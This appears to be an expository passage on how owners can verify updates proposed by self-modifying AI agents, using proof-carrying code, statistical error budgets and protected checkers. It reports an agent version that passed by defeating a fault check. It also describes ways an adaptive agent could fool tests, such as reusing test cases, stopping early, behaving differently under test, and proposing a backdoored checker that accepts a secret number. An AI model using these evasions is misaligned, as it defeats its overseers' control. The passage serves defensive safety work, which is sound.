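In one example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero.

Suppose an author's program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise adds one to the data word. The host works backwards through the instructions and collects the condition under which every memory access is allowed:

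(the tag is readable) and (if the tag ≠ 0, the data word is readable and writable)

The policy grants all of this, so the proof takes only a few lines. If the author deletes the test for zero, the condition becomes "the tag is readable, and the data word is readable and writable". That does not follow from the policy, so the author cannot prove it. The host derives the condition from the code it has received, which stops an author from attaching a proof about a different program. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

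Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. The filters then ran without further safety checks and were faster than those produced by three other methods. Producing the proofs was harder than checking them. It was fully automatic for these filters, which contain no loops, but it cannot be automatic for all programs. An AI agent could produce the proofs, since the host checks the finished proof and does not rely on how it was made.

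Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* explains that the host needs to trust only the proof checker and the soundness of its own policy. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a version in which this trusted part is under 2,700 lines long. It cites an earlier study of Java-enabled web browsers that found about one security flaw per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the checker would contain about one flaw. However, the checker is short enough for people to examine in machine language, so they don't need to trust a compiler either.

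Repeated attempts can help a dishonest author get a bad update past human reviewers, but not past a sound checker and policy, which reject every bad proposal. If either the checker or the policy has a flaw, an agent with 10,000 attempts may well find it, so the owner should investigate rejected proofs as well as rejected code.

The guarantee covers only what the policy specifies. A sandbox can be memory-safe and still let every program read the list of passwords. To stop the earlier two-part attack on the sandbox's list of exempt programs, the owner would need a policy that forbids ordinary programs from changing anything the sandbox reads. An owner who did not think to include this rule could get a valid proof for a sandbox that is still open to the attack.

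### Tests in place of proofs

For some changes, nobody can write a useful proof. For example, whether new instructions make an AI agent better at repairing software depends on how a language model responds to them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for AI systems, and their *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead.

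Their system starts with one coding agent, which studies its test results, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. In the experiments on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, a version that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the best two then attempted another 140. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Only the code around the underlying language models changed. An agent developed on one set of tasks also did better on the other, so the gains extended beyond the tests used for selection.

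The 40% threshold was a rule of thumb based on the noise in trial runs. A version with a true success rate of 40% will usually score between 28% and 52% on 60 tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept this imprecision because they keep weaker versions in case a later improvement builds on one. That is reasonable for a search inside an isolated environment, but a publisher should run a separate acceptance check on the version it selects. In a side experiment, one version earned a perfect score by defeating the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault.

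### Working an error budget

A publisher can limit the total chance of ever accepting a bad update by treating it as a budget and giving each proposal a share. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to π²/6, a publisher who wants a total below 1% can give proposal number k the share

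α(k) = 0.01 × 6 / (π²k²)

The shares never add up to more than 1%, even if the proposals never stop. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) includes this schedule among several valid ones for programs that modify themselves.

Hoeffding's inequality turns each share into a number of trials. Suppose each trial scores between 0 and 1, and the trials are independent. The chance that the average of n trials exceeds the true average by a margin m or more is then at most e^(−2nm²). Setting this equal to the proposal's share gives

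n = ln(1/α(k)) / (2m²)

Suppose the owner requires a sandbox to block more than 90% of attacks picked at random from a large collection, and accepts a new version only if it blocks at least 95% of the attacks in the test. The margin m is then 0.05. The first proposal's share is 0.61%, and ln(1/0.0061) is about 5.1, which gives roughly 1,020 trials.

| Proposal | Share of the budget | Trials against a fixed standard | Trials against the current version |
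|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.61% | 1,020 | 4,080 |
| 10th | 0.0061% | 1,940 | 7,770 |
| 100th | 0.000061% | 2,860 | 11,450 |
| 1,000th | 0.00000061% | 3,780 | 15,130 |

The last column applies when each trial runs the old and new versions on the same task and records the difference in their scores. The difference can be anything from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so it requires four times as many trials. The number of trials grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the share. If the owner knew there would be exactly 100 proposals, an equal split would need about 1,840 trials for each. The declining schedule uses about a third more trials over those 100 proposals, but the owner does not have to know the number in advance.

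These figures limit only the risk of accepting a bad version. A sandbox that truly blocks 95% of attacks would reach the 95% mark in only about half of such tests. Giving that sandbox a 90% chance of acceptance takes up to about 2,850 trials for the first proposal and 5,620 for the hundredth, according to a formula from Wu and colleagues, adjusted for scores between 0 and 1. However, Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the trials needed when success rates are far from 50%. For a 90% standard, a sharper bound reduces the number from 1,020 to about 310 for the first proposal and from 2,860 to about 860 for the hundredth.

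### What the budget costs in practice

Wu and colleagues tried their method on an image-recognition program, with a total budget of 5% for two attempts. The first new version was 11.9 points more accurate in 25,000 paired trials, and the system installed it. The second scored 0.4 points better during development but 0.02 points worse in the confirmation test, so the system kept the first. Each confirmation took about half a minute, compared with about four hours of logged training and development testing, so a strict final test adds very little time when training takes this long.

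The benefit of the budget was less clear in their simulations. In one, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Accepting whatever did better on eight sample tasks let in at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The budget let in none but needed nearly nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test of each proposal also let in none, with slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. In four other simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%, mostly by excluding changes that made no difference, but it also excluded useful changes, which made the final results worse.

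*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports a stronger version of the same problem. It compares five acceptance rules for agents that modify their own instructions, memory and tools, using three sets of tasks and two language models. Each run had 30 rounds and only 200 test examples. Two rules based on Wu and colleagues' method, with a strict total budget, accepted zero and three updates in 900 rounds each. This is expected, because with 200 paired trials and the 1% budget, the first proposal would need to score about 23 points higher than the current version to be accepted.

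At the other extreme, when a rule accepted any update with a higher score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates were no improvement, compared with 2.78% under TRUST, the researchers' own rule. The average final gains were much closer, at 23.6 points for the simple rule and 24.8 for TRUST, but the agents' worst drop was about 5 points under the simple rule and 0.05 under TRUST.

TRUST accepts more updates because it limits only the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, while a strict budget limits the chance of accepting even one. In the main tests, the permitted share was 30%, and an update counted as bad only if it lost at least 10 points. This may be fine for an agent's writing style, but a single bad update to the sandbox or the verifier can be enough to lose control of a machine. Several accepted losses of 9 points could also add up to a large one. Wu and colleagues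 cite a study of medical software by Feng and colleagues, who call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Comparing every version with the same fixed standard, as in the sandbox example, prevents it.

### Assumptions that an adaptive proposer breaks

The budget holds as long as each test is valid for the version under test, even if the proposals are not independent. An agent may therefore learn from every rejection, but its learning can make the tests invalid in several ways.

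**Fresh test cases.** The owner has to finalize the new version before drawing the test cases. If the owner reuses the same cases in every round, the agent can adapt to them and score higher without improving. Gao and colleagues correct for reuse by requiring more evidence when a case has appeared before. In one setting, 23% of accepted updates were not improvements without the correction, and a strong correction reduced that to zero. But they have no method for choosing the correction's strength, so an owner who faces a determined agent should use new cases.

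The table assumes that the owner chooses the number of trials beforehand and looks at the result once. An agent that can stop a test while it is ahead will pass too often. TRUST and the method of Wu and colleagues both allow constant checking by treating each trial as a bet on the new version, starting with a stake of 1. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α(k) is at most α(k). With the shares above, the stake has to grow about 164-fold for the first proposal and 1.6 million-fold for the hundredth.

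Every test that starts must use up its share, even if it crashes. An agent that could restart the count, or test many versions and report only one, would get the first proposal's large share every time. Wu and colleagues therefore record each share permanently before revealing any results.

Test cases need to resemble real use, because a program that behaves differently when it detects a test will pass any number of trials. Random trials are also unlikely to find rare triggers. If one input in a million opens the sandbox, 2,860 trials have about a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the input can use it at will.

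For this last reason, a statistical test should never be the only check on a trusted layer. It suits questions about average performance, such as how often a sandbox interrupts legitimate work. The owner needs a proof, or a person who has read the code with this question in mind, to check that no input can open the sandbox.

### When the update replaces the checker

All of these checks assume that the proposer cannot change the checker. Wu and colleagues put the evaluation program, the test data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that proposals are not allowed to alter. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot modify the process that selects among them. But checkers also have bugs, so somebody has to be able to update them.

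TUF requires the old root key holders to approve each new root file, which is a natural model for updating the checker. This preserves the chain of authority but does not show that the new file is correct. The chain also starts from a root file that the client received out of band.

A checker that approves its own successor has the same limits. Suppose the agent proposes a checker that accepts everything the old one accepts, plus any program that contains a certain secret number. The new checker passes all the owner's tests, since no test case contains the number. Schmidhuber's machine has the same problem, because it may change even the definition of its goal. *Goedel Machines* allows such a change only if the new definition is provably better according to the old one. An owner could apply the same rule to a proof checker by requiring a proof that the new version accepts nothing the old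 one would reject. The old checker could verify that proof, and no such proof would exist for the checker with the secret number.

The rule does not help an owner who wants to accept something the old policy forbids, and it does not show that the first policy was sound. Gödel proved that a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. People therefore have to judge the first checker and policy themselves, and deliver them by a route the agent does not control.

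Updates that no proof covers need other protection. A publisher has three main options, each with its own costs.

A *separate offline root* gives the checker its own repository and key holders, so that someone who steals the ordinary release keys, or an agent that influences ordinary releases, cannot replace the checker. The owner has to find more key holders and arrange more signing events, and could also lose this second set of keys. Signing should take the holders little time, as it does at Sigstore.

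In a *slower release*, the old and new checkers run side by side for, say, 30 days, and people investigate every proposal on which the checkers' results differ. This takes twice the computing time and delays the repair of known flaws. An owner can avoid the delay by putting the new checker into service at once but requiring both checkers to accept each proposal, which can only make acceptance stricter. However, the new checker could then reject everything, including its own repair, so the holders of the separate root need the power to remove it without its approval.

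*Human approval* takes the most time. If a careful reader covers 200 lines an hour, three people need about 40 hours in total to read a 2,700-line checker. A test system of 100,000 lines would take them 1,500 hours, and in practice nobody would read it. The owner can save more time by keeping the checker small than by finding faster readers.

| Measure | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
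| Separate offline root | More key holders and more keys to lose | A flawed checker that the holders approve |
| Slower release | Double running costs, and delay in fixing known flaws | A flaw that no proposal triggers during the wait |
| Human approval | About 40 hours for 2,700 lines and three readers | A flaw that all the readers miss |

The measures fail in different ways, so the owner of a trusted layer should use all three, which is practical if the checker changes only once or twice a year. The owner should also test each new checker on the original collection of bad proposals, and people should compare it with the first approved version as well as its immediate predecessor. Otherwise a series of small relaxations, each acceptable to the previous checker, could produce a checker that the owner would have refused at the start.
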